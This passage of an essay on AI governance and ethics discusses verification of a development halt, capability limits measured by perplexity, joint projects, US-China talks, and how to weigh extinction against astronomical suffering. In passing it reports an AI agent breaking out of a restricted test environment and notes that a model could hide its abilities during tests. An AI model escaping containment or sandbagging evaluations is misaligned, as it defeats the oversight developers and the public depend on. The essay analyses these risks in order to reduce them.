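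The longer a secret project takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If a project takes ten years and each annual inspection has an independent 30% chance of finding it, inspectors will catch it about 97% of the time. If better methods cut the project to two years, they will catch it only 51% of the time.

The state's decision to cheat also depends on how dangerous it thinks its secret AI is. If it thought the AI had only a 10% chance of working and that a failure would do it no harm, its expected gain from undetected cheating would be 100 instead of 1,000. If it expected a failure to kill everyone, it might not want to cheat at all. Persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore deter some cheating that inspectors would otherwise have to catch.

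### A shared limit on capability

A softer agreement would let developers continue up to a common limit and raise that limit as safety methods improved. Many people who build AI want something like this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they had petitioned the US government in July to help create the tools for a slowdown. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no lab felt able to slow down alone and that the petition called for an international framework.

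On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also wrote that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

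According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. A single company can evidently stop for a while, but OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, which is why it wants shared rules.

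To measure capability, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −log(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, so lower scores are better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

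Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but raised three problems with basing a limit on loss.

Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using a score that combines many abilities. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 and o3 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

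Companies could also evade the limit by changing their training so that a model's loss looked worse without making the model less capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practice), and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised another difficulty, that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

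Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), they depend on how each developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/100. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on that word is 100. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/10, so its perplexity is 10, although it predicted the word no better.

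A limit based on pretraining scores could miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period came from other kinds of training. Pretraining has since improved quickly again. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several and wants every leading laboratory to publish its scores.

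Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These properties are closer to what people fear, but measuring them requires tests, and a model that can hide its abilities might do so during them.

Companies can take some steps without waiting for an agreement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and in future it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Fourteen days is very short compared with the year or two Amodei wants for alignment work, but if every company adopted the rule, they could lengthen the wait together without any falling behind.

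A capability limit would tend to keep several developers level, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. This could make cheating more tempting, since if five companies are all at the limit, one small secret step puts any of them in first place. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Daniel would probably welcome both parts. Ruth might want the delay but worry about adding more powers that could threaten each other.

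### Building it together

If the leading states merged their AI projects, the race between them would end only if no member kept a second project at home, so a joint project needs many of the same inspections as a halt. It also gives a cheater a better start than a halt does, because a member could secretly copy the model's weights and leave with a finished model, whereas a country that leaves a joint nuclear plant cannot take the reactor with it. The partners could reduce this risk by storing the weights where no single member could get at them.

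In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy. An international authority would have controlled the most dangerous parts of the industry, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would not give up its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the talks failed. A country that led in AI would face a similar dispute about when to give up its lead.

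Voting rules could matter as much as inspections. Suppose a project has five members, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognizing that the next step is dangerous. If any member can stop the project, there is an 83% chance that someone will. If stopping it takes a majority, the chance is only 16%. But a member could also use its veto to demand concessions, or to block reform of rules that turned out to be bad but benefited it.

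If the project succeeded, its board would control the most powerful AI in the world. Ruth would have a unipolar outcome without a conquest, but she would still have to worry about a ruthless government or official taking over the board.

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda also from MIRI, compares an international halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rates each scenario on four risks, including humans losing control of AI and the world becoming stuck with a harmful regime or harmful values.

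| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that the world would need to stop dangerous AI development on demand. A *halt* means using the off switch until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed without a catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. The distinction is politically useful because people who disagree about whether to halt now can still agree to build the off switch.

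In the national project scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for this plan, including staying ahead, avoiding war, avoiding misaligned AI and preventing a power grab at home. If the government had an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, its chance of meeting all seven would be about 21%.

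Light-Touch is similar to the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could last, since they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to their security. In Threat of Sabotage, states hold back because rivals would attack any project that got too far ahead, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. This requires a delicate level of security, high enough to keep AI from terrorists but low enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

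The ratings are judgments by people who expect superintelligence to escape human control by default if anyone builds it soon. Someone more optimistic about alignment would lower the ratings for loss of control. That would make the national project look better, but its ratings for war and lock-in would still be high. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

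For Daniel, the halt is clearly the best of the four scenarios on these ratings. The table has no column for suffering, so Ruth would have to look mainly at war and lock-in. The halt is the only scenario with a low risk of war, but its risk of lock-in is no lower than that of Light-Touch or Threat of Sabotage. If she mainly feared a permanent tyranny, she would have less reason than Daniel to choose the halt.

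### Tomasik's case for cooperation

Tomasik favors cooperation out of concern for suffering. In passages written mostly in 2014, Tomasik worried that AI might become like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries cannot stop building because of arms races. People rush into new technologies partly to avoid losing out to competitors, while a singleton, including one that began as an agreement, could think through the consequences first. Tomasik sees wars and arms races as coordination failures and suggests that more dialogue and less "us versus them" prejudice could be valuable.

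Losing a race might also be less disastrous than racers assume. Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. A country that alone had superintelligence might show similar restraint, and Ruth could take some comfort in that. But the country would also have far better tools for surveillance and control, so its monopoly might last without any violence, which would give her very little comfort.

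Tomasik leaves open whether an AI that escaped human control would cause more suffering than the alternatives. For someone with Ruth's priority, then, keeping humans in charge is not enough to justify a treaty. The clearest benefit of a treaty is that it would give the powers less reason to threaten and fight one another.

### What could go wrong with a treaty

Ruth might worry that the powers would enforce a treaty by threatening each other with horrors. A penalty of 4,000 makes up for poor inspections only if the state believes the others will carry it out, and the surest way to convince it is to make the punishment automatic. But then an inspector's mistake could trigger the punishment. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%. Ruth would therefore prefer penalties that take away benefits, such as chips and trade, even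 though they would require better inspections.

A treaty could also make bad rules permanent. Suppose its members banned dangerous AI but let each government treat its digital workers however it liked. If all the governments profited from those workers, they might never want to change the rule. An organization that could find and shut down any AI project on Earth could also suppress anyone who challenged the governments behind it.

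Daniel has more reason to fear hidden projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge germ-weapons program. The convention did not require routine inspections. A hidden AI project could be worse for Daniel than an open one, because its developers could not ask many outsiders to check their safety work.

He would also worry about the treaty's sudden collapse. Tomasik warns that cooperation between factions that still disagree could break down. Suppose that when a halt begins, a state would need five years to build superintelligence, but after twenty years of improvements in chips and methods it would need only six months. If the treaty then failed, the new race would leave far less time for caution than the one the treaty had stopped. The outcome would depend on whether alignment researchers had used the twenty years well. Members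 could reduce the danger by limiting chip production as well as chip use.

Ruth and Daniel might disagree about how long the treaty should last. Ruth might want it to expire every ten years unless its members renew it, so that bad terms would not last forever. But if each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the treaty would have only a 59% chance of surviving five of them. Daniel might prefer a permanent treaty whose members could change particular rules by a large majority.

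### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

A halt or a joint project would need both the United States and China, and a limit on capability would achieve little if either country's companies ignored it. The two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026, after a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this text alongside the Chinese government's, which makes the same two commitments but calls the technology AI. Both governments planned another exchange for November.

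ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications. These channels could help prevent an accident like Critch's "Flash War", because a government whose system malfunctioned could warn the other government before that government retaliated, but they would not reveal a secret project. The quoted passages on AI set no limit on development, give neither side a right to inspect the other and include no penalties.

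Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish those guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's spoken account of a broad principle, with nothing specific for inspectors to check. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

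The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Such restrictions may slow a rival, but they can also make a later treaty harder to enforce. In the first compliance example, a country caught cheating would lose 40. Suppose 15 of that came from losing access to American chips. A country that had already lost access would have only 25 left to lose, so inspectors would have to catch it about 29% of the time, instead of 20%, to deter it from cheating.

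## Choosing when less suffering means more extinction risk

If talks between Washington and Beijing failed, a government that led in AI would have to choose between racing for dominance and living with powerful rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing carries a 30% chance of human extinction and a 2% chance of astronomical suffering, while living with rivals carries chances of 20% and 4%. Racing has the higher extinction risk because haste leaves less time for safety work. Its suffering risk is lower only if a single winner would cause less suffering than rivals would, which is far from certain.

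### How heavily suffering must weigh

Count extinction as 1 unit of badness and the suffering outcome as w units. The expected badness of each choice is then:

racing = 0.30 + 0.02w

divided power = 0.20 + 0.04w

Racing is preferable only to someone who considers the suffering outcome more than five times as bad as extinction (w > 5). Ruth thinks a terrible future is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. Extinction would mean losing the good future, and the terrible future would mean losing it and adding a hundred times as much harm, so her w is 101 and she would race. Daniel thinks the terrible future is only as bad as the good one is good, so his w is 2 and he would not race.

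An international agreement might do better. Suppose one that held would carry a 15% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of astronomical suffering.

| Alternative to racing | Extinction | Astronomical suffering | Racing is better above a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave power divided | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| An agreement that holds | 15% | 3% | 15 |
| An attempt that fails half the time and leaves power divided | 17.5% | 3.5% | 8.3 |

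The agreement is better than divided power at every weight because it carries lower risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. Someone with a weight of 10 would race if there were no chance of an agreement, but would negotiate if the talks had more than a two-thirds chance of success. Failed talks might also leave the powers more hostile. If failure meant a 25% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of astronomical suffering, talks with a 50% chance of success would be no better on average than leaving power divided.

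Ruth gives suffering so much weight that she would race even if the agreement were certain to hold. Before she acts on this, she should examine where that weight comes from and whether extinction would prevent the suffering she fears.

### How bad extinction would be

A person's weight depends on how bad they think extinction is as well as on how much they care about suffering. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the condition that follows. Almost everyone agrees that an AI that killed all humans would do something terrible to its victims. Philosophers disagree about the condition that follows:

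- On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of humanity would not be bad at all.
- On *further-loss views*, such as Parfit's, extinction is also bad because future people, art and scientific discoveries would never exist. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
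- On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without humans would be better than one with them, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to nature.

The difference between the first two views can greatly change the weight. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. Suppose a terrible future would contain a trillion tormented people, and each tormented life is ten times as bad as the loss of an ordinary one. On an equivalence view, extinction means losing the 8 billion people now alive, so the terrible future is about 1,250 times as bad. On a further-loss view that uses Sagan's figure, extinction means losing 500 trillion lives. The terrible future means losing those lives too, and its torment is as bad as losing another 10 trillion, so it is only about 1.02 times as bad as extinction.

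Two people equally horrified by torment could therefore disagree about racing because only one of them counts people who may never be born. The result also depends on the size of the terrible future. If it contained 500 trillion tormented people, the weight on the further-loss view would rise to 11, which is high enough to make racing better than divided power but too low to make it better than a reliable agreement.

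Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* suggests that a view is clearly downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Ruth should not use this ratio directly as her weight, because extinction would kill billions of people who want to live, as well as preventing future happiness.

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still considers extinction by AI an almost unimaginable catastrophe. It might even be worse than the deaths alone would make it, because people who knew humanity was ending could not take comfort in the thought that others would carry on.

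Even most pro-extinctionists reject killing everyone, though a few radicals disagree. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. A person can believe that an empty world would be better without believing that anyone may bring it about by force.

Torres also warns that people who want to prevent "human extinction" may mean different things by the term. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. That definition would include an AI, so humanity could survive a takeover in which the AI killed every human being, including Daniel and everyone he knows.

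### When extinction does not end suffering

The calculation so far treats extinction and astronomical suffering as separate outcomes. That is reasonable for a pandemic that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to settle space. But an AI that killed humanity might settle other planets. If it then created vast numbers of workers or simulated people who could suffer, both outcomes would occur.

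If 10% of the extinctions in the example lead to astronomical suffering, racing has a 27% chance of extinction without such suffering and a 5% chance of astronomical suffering. With divided power, those chances are 18% and 6%. Racing then reduces the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point instead of two, compared with divided power.

| Share of extinctions followed by astronomical suffering | Racing beats divided power above a weight of | Racing beats a reliable agreement above a weight of |
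|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 57 |
| 10% | 9 | Never |
| 20% | Never | Never |

"Never" means that racing no longer reduces suffering, so nothing offsets the extra extinctions. Even if Ruth keeps her weight of 101 and cares no more about survival than before, she should prefer a reliable agreement to racing once the share is above about 6%, and even divided power to racing once it is above about 19%.

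The table assumes that AI causes all the extinctions. If nuclear or biological war caused half of the extinctions under divided power, that half would leave no AI behind to settle space. Racing would then stop reducing suffering relative to divided power at a share of 10%.

The share could be low. Tomasik points out that an AI might need intelligent robots to set up factories on a new planet but could then run them with simple, inflexible machines. An AI that made paperclips could leave the finished ones alone, while people might want computers to keep generating conscious experiences. But the AI would probably devote several planets' worth of computing power to science and to planning for an alien invasion. Some systems may also be too complex to understand without simulating them in detail, and those simulations might contain minds.

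### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik compares the suffering that a typical rogue AI might cause with the suffering in a future run by an AI with human-inspired values. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and Tomasik calls them "made-up". Negative numbers stand for suffering, and the positive one for suffering prevented.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of programs that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
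| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Preserved wild animals and simulations of nature | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

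Human empathy lowers some of the numbers in the second column, because people might choose gentler experiments. But people are also more interested than a random AI would be in creating minds like their own, and they might not notice the suffering of simulated insects in the background of a party.

Tomasik gives no totals, and the gap of about 18 between the two sums is too small to mean anything. If simulations that people valued caused 80 units of suffering instead of 100, the human-inspired future would come out better. A rogue AI might also aim to reduce something, such as cancer, and would then want a smaller universe. Tomasik suggests that this could change the −100 for a larger universe to +50, which would bring the rogue AI's sum to −60, a change about eight times as large as the gap. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars" and may leave out whatever matters most.

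Ruth therefore can't use the estimates to choose between a rogue AI and human control. They do give her a reason to doubt that an AI takeover would bring relief from suffering, since the rogue AI's sum is almost as bad as the sum for human control. They also raise the uncomfortable possibility that a universe with neither humans nor AI would be better than both, since it would score zero.

### Whether preventing extinction helps people like Ruth

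Gloor argues that if humans died out from a cause other than AI, they would never settle space and so could never spread suffering there. He concludes that, on a downside-focused view, work to reduce these non-AI extinction risks looks unpromising and may even do harm. AI is an exception, because work that prevents a misaligned AI from taking over may also prevent the suffering it would cause afterwards.

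Most disasters would probably leave survivors. Gloor estimates that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe has roughly an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement, because the survivors' descendants would rebuild. But the rebuilt civilization might have worse values or a more dangerous balance of power. Preventing the catastrophe therefore makes space settlement more likely, which could increase suffering, but it may also make whoever settles space less dangerous, which could reduce it.

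Suppose today's civilization has a 3% chance of causing astronomical suffering, and humanity has an 87% chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering if the rebuilt civilization would have more than about a 3.4% chance of causing such suffering, which is only 15% higher than today's risk. At the two ends of Gloor's range for the chance of recovery, the risk would have to be about 8% or 25% higher than today's. Gloor thinks the rebuilt civilization would probably be worse, but tentatively guesses that it would not be worse by enough for preventing the catastrophe to reduce expected suffering. No one can estimate the dangers of a rebuilt civilization precisely enough to be sure.

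Other writers disagree. One contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that extreme outcomes determine most of the future's expected value. The contributor expects human survival to be good on balance because agents that deliberately pursue good things are more likely than agents that pursue bad ones. This argument holds only if enough happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Another contributor argues that, even on standard utilitarian assumptions, some suffering might be too bad for any amount of happiness to justify.

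### Why Ruth should not make extinction more likely

Declining to work on pandemic defenses is very different from undermining them. Gloor writes that "downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks" and that they should look for more cooperative ways to improve the future.

One reason not to try to end humanity to prevent suffering is that the attempt could easily backfire. Gloor estimates that most biological or nuclear disasters would leave survivors who eventually rebuilt, so a person who tried this would probably kill a huge number of people and leave a more dangerous civilization behind. An AI used for the same purpose might cause more suffering than humans would have.

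Ruth also has a reason to cooperate with Daniel. If her allies spent money to make extinction more likely and his spent the same amount to make it less likely, their efforts might cancel out. Suppose that either group could instead use its money to make rival powers less hostile, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point and the chance of astronomical suffering by 0.2 points. If both did so, they would cut extinction risk by 2 points and the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.4 points, and Ruth would get much more of what she wants than she would by fighting Daniel.

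Doubt about ethics also counts against extreme action, though how much depends on how Ruth handles it. Suppose she is 80% sure that her own weight of 101 is right and gives a 20% chance to Daniel's weight of 2. If she averages the weights, she gets about 81 and still prefers racing over a reliable agreement. But she could equally well set the badness of the suffering outcome at 1 and average the badness of extinction, which is 1/101 on her view and 1/2 on Daniel's. That gives about 0.108, which corresponds to a weight of about 9, and she would then prefer the agreement. The two calculations use the same beliefs but give different results because the two theories provide no way to compare a unit of badness in one with a unit in the other.

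Gloor mentions an alternative to simple averaging, an imagined *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems. The delegates bargain, so a minority can concede what it cares little about to block what it considers disastrous. Daniel's 20% of the delegates would presumably bargain to prevent extinction, and in return they might support strong safeguards against cruelty.

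On a more ambitious argument from moral uncertainty, even a small doubt about downside-focused ethics should make preventing extinction a top priority, because if humanity survives, wiser descendants can study the question and decide not to settle space if that would be wrong. Gloor thinks people give this argument far too much weight. Descendants who were wise, humane and firmly in control would avoid most terrible futures anyway. The danger comes mainly from futures in which such people never get control, and in those nobody would use the option humanity had preserved. Gloor still accepts that keeping the option open has some value, since later generations may learn things that change the whole question.

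Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers when it is acceptable to impose risk on others. A driver may put pedestrians in slightly more danger to get an injured person to the hospital, but it would be wrong to do so just to increase someone's pleasure. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a flourishing civilization should generally avoid raising the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, because the future victims would not have consented and other people would get the benefits.

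This principle does not clearly favor Ruth, even though she would race to prevent suffering rather than to create pleasure. The driver in the example adds only a little danger and has a good chance of helping. In the original figures, however, racing adds ten percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, which is 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. It lowers the chance of astronomical suffering by at most two points, and nobody has asked those 8 billion people for their consent.

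Daniel could object that Knutsson starts from a one-sided view of what matters. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists and sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. Someone who thinks happy future lives are valuable would accept a little more risk of suffering to make them possible. Daniel could still agree that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it.

### Whether these reasons are too fragile

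A critic could reply that these arguments make Ruth's restraint depend on circumstances. If she became certain of her values, found a reliable way to end all life and knew that nobody could retaliate, the arguments from uncertainty and mutual benefit would no longer apply. A person whose ethics would permit mass killing under those conditions is hard to trust with power.

Gloor offers a way to make the restraint part of morality itself. On this account, morality includes both care for others, which may focus mainly on suffering, and respect for other people's life goals, including their wish to go on living and to have descendants. Someone who accepts both has a reason not to kill everyone, even when certain of success. Gloor adds the condition that the future must be good enough for people to want it to continue.

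Virtue ethics could provide similar support. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding suggests that virtues can guide people when other moral views give no answer. A compassionate and honest person can refuse to plan a massacre without first predicting its long-term effects. Vinding also notes that people without a commitment to virtue might be more likely to do extreme harm, so even someone who judges actions only by their results may have reason to encourage that commitment.

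The critic's objection also applies to some people who share Daniel's priority. A classical utilitarian's refusal to build a partly hellish civilization would depend on how much happiness came with it, just as Ruth's refusal to end humanity might depend on her circumstances.

These replies work for people who accept duties of respect or virtue, but not for someone who believes that only the total amount of suffering matters. That person's restraint does depend on facts about the world, though these are unlikely to change soon. People will go on objecting to being killed, and no one can reliably predict whether a catastrophe would reduce suffering. That dependence is still a good reason to keep anyone with such a narrow view, on either side, from having sole control of a powerful AI.

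### Measures that help with both risks

Sotala and Gloor advise people with different values to work together on measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, or that reduce both. Ruth and Daniel can both support such measures without changing how much weight they give to preventing suffering or extinction.

Reducing hostility between governments and between AI companies would help both Daniel and Ruth. It helps Daniel because teams in the racing model described earlier take fewer risks when they mind a rival's success less. It also helps Ruth, since less hostile powers have less reason to threaten or take revenge on each other. Suppose better relations cut the risks of divided power from 20% and 4% to 18% and 3.5%. Racing would then be preferable only above a weight of 8 instead of 5, so some people who had favored racing would no longer do so.

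Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also make them better able to defend themselves. Such help relieves suffering now and could discourage later wars by making aggression less rewarding.

Keeping cruel people from power would serve Daniel's priorities as well as Ruth's, because leaders who care little about other people's deaths may start wars or take reckless risks with AI. Both Daniel and Ruth would want safeguards that a government could not use against its ordinary opponents.

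Developers could also make AI systems less likely to carry out threats, so that fewer threats end in war or torment. But if only one power did this, its rivals might exploit it, so Ruth and Daniel should both want the standard to apply to every major developer. Surrogate goals might help in the meantime.

Gloor recommends AI that people can still correct after its release, which would give them more time to notice a mistake. Early systems might also have limited goals, such as preventing an arms race, instead of trying to carry out a complete set of human values. Tomasik adds that developers can try to make failures less harmful. If people lost control of an AI, it would be much better if its goal were to have less of something than to have as much of it as possible.

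### Where Ruth and Daniel would still disagree

Daniel might want to store food, seeds and technical knowledge so that survivors could rebuild after a global disaster. Gloor thinks making recovery more likely would, by itself, probably be bad from a downside-focused view, because it would lead to more space settlement, perhaps by a civilization more dangerous than today's. Ruth might still support emergency food supplies if they mainly made recovery faster and less violent, since survivors who kept more of their institutions might be less dangerous.

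Alignment research could also divide them, because an AI with nearly the right values might cause more suffering than one with unrelated goals. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to create huge numbers of happy simulated people but simplifies them to save computing power, which drives them mad. The risk of such a *near miss* may be greatest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to control it.

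Suppose a research program would cut the chance of extinction from 40% to 30% but raise the chance of astronomical suffering from 1% to 1.5%, because more failures would be near misses. Anyone with a weight below 20 should support it, so Daniel would and Ruth would not. If the researchers chose methods that failed more safely, so that the chance of astronomical suffering rose only to 1.05%, the limit would be 200 and Ruth would support the program too. Gloor expects broad agreement about such methods, at least while short timelines don't put researchers under strong pressure. In a race, a developer might skip the extra safeguards because they would take too long.

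Even after solving alignment, people could still disagree about settling space. Daniel might want independent settlements soon so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Knutsson lists the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals as a basic risk factor for astronomical suffering, and settlements would give those individuals room. Gloor notes that someone with a strongly downside-focused view might prefer a small paradise on Earth to one spread across many galaxies, because something could go wrong during the expansion. Ruth might therefore ask Daniel to wait until every settlement had reliable protections against cruelty, but he might worry that humanity would not survive the delay.
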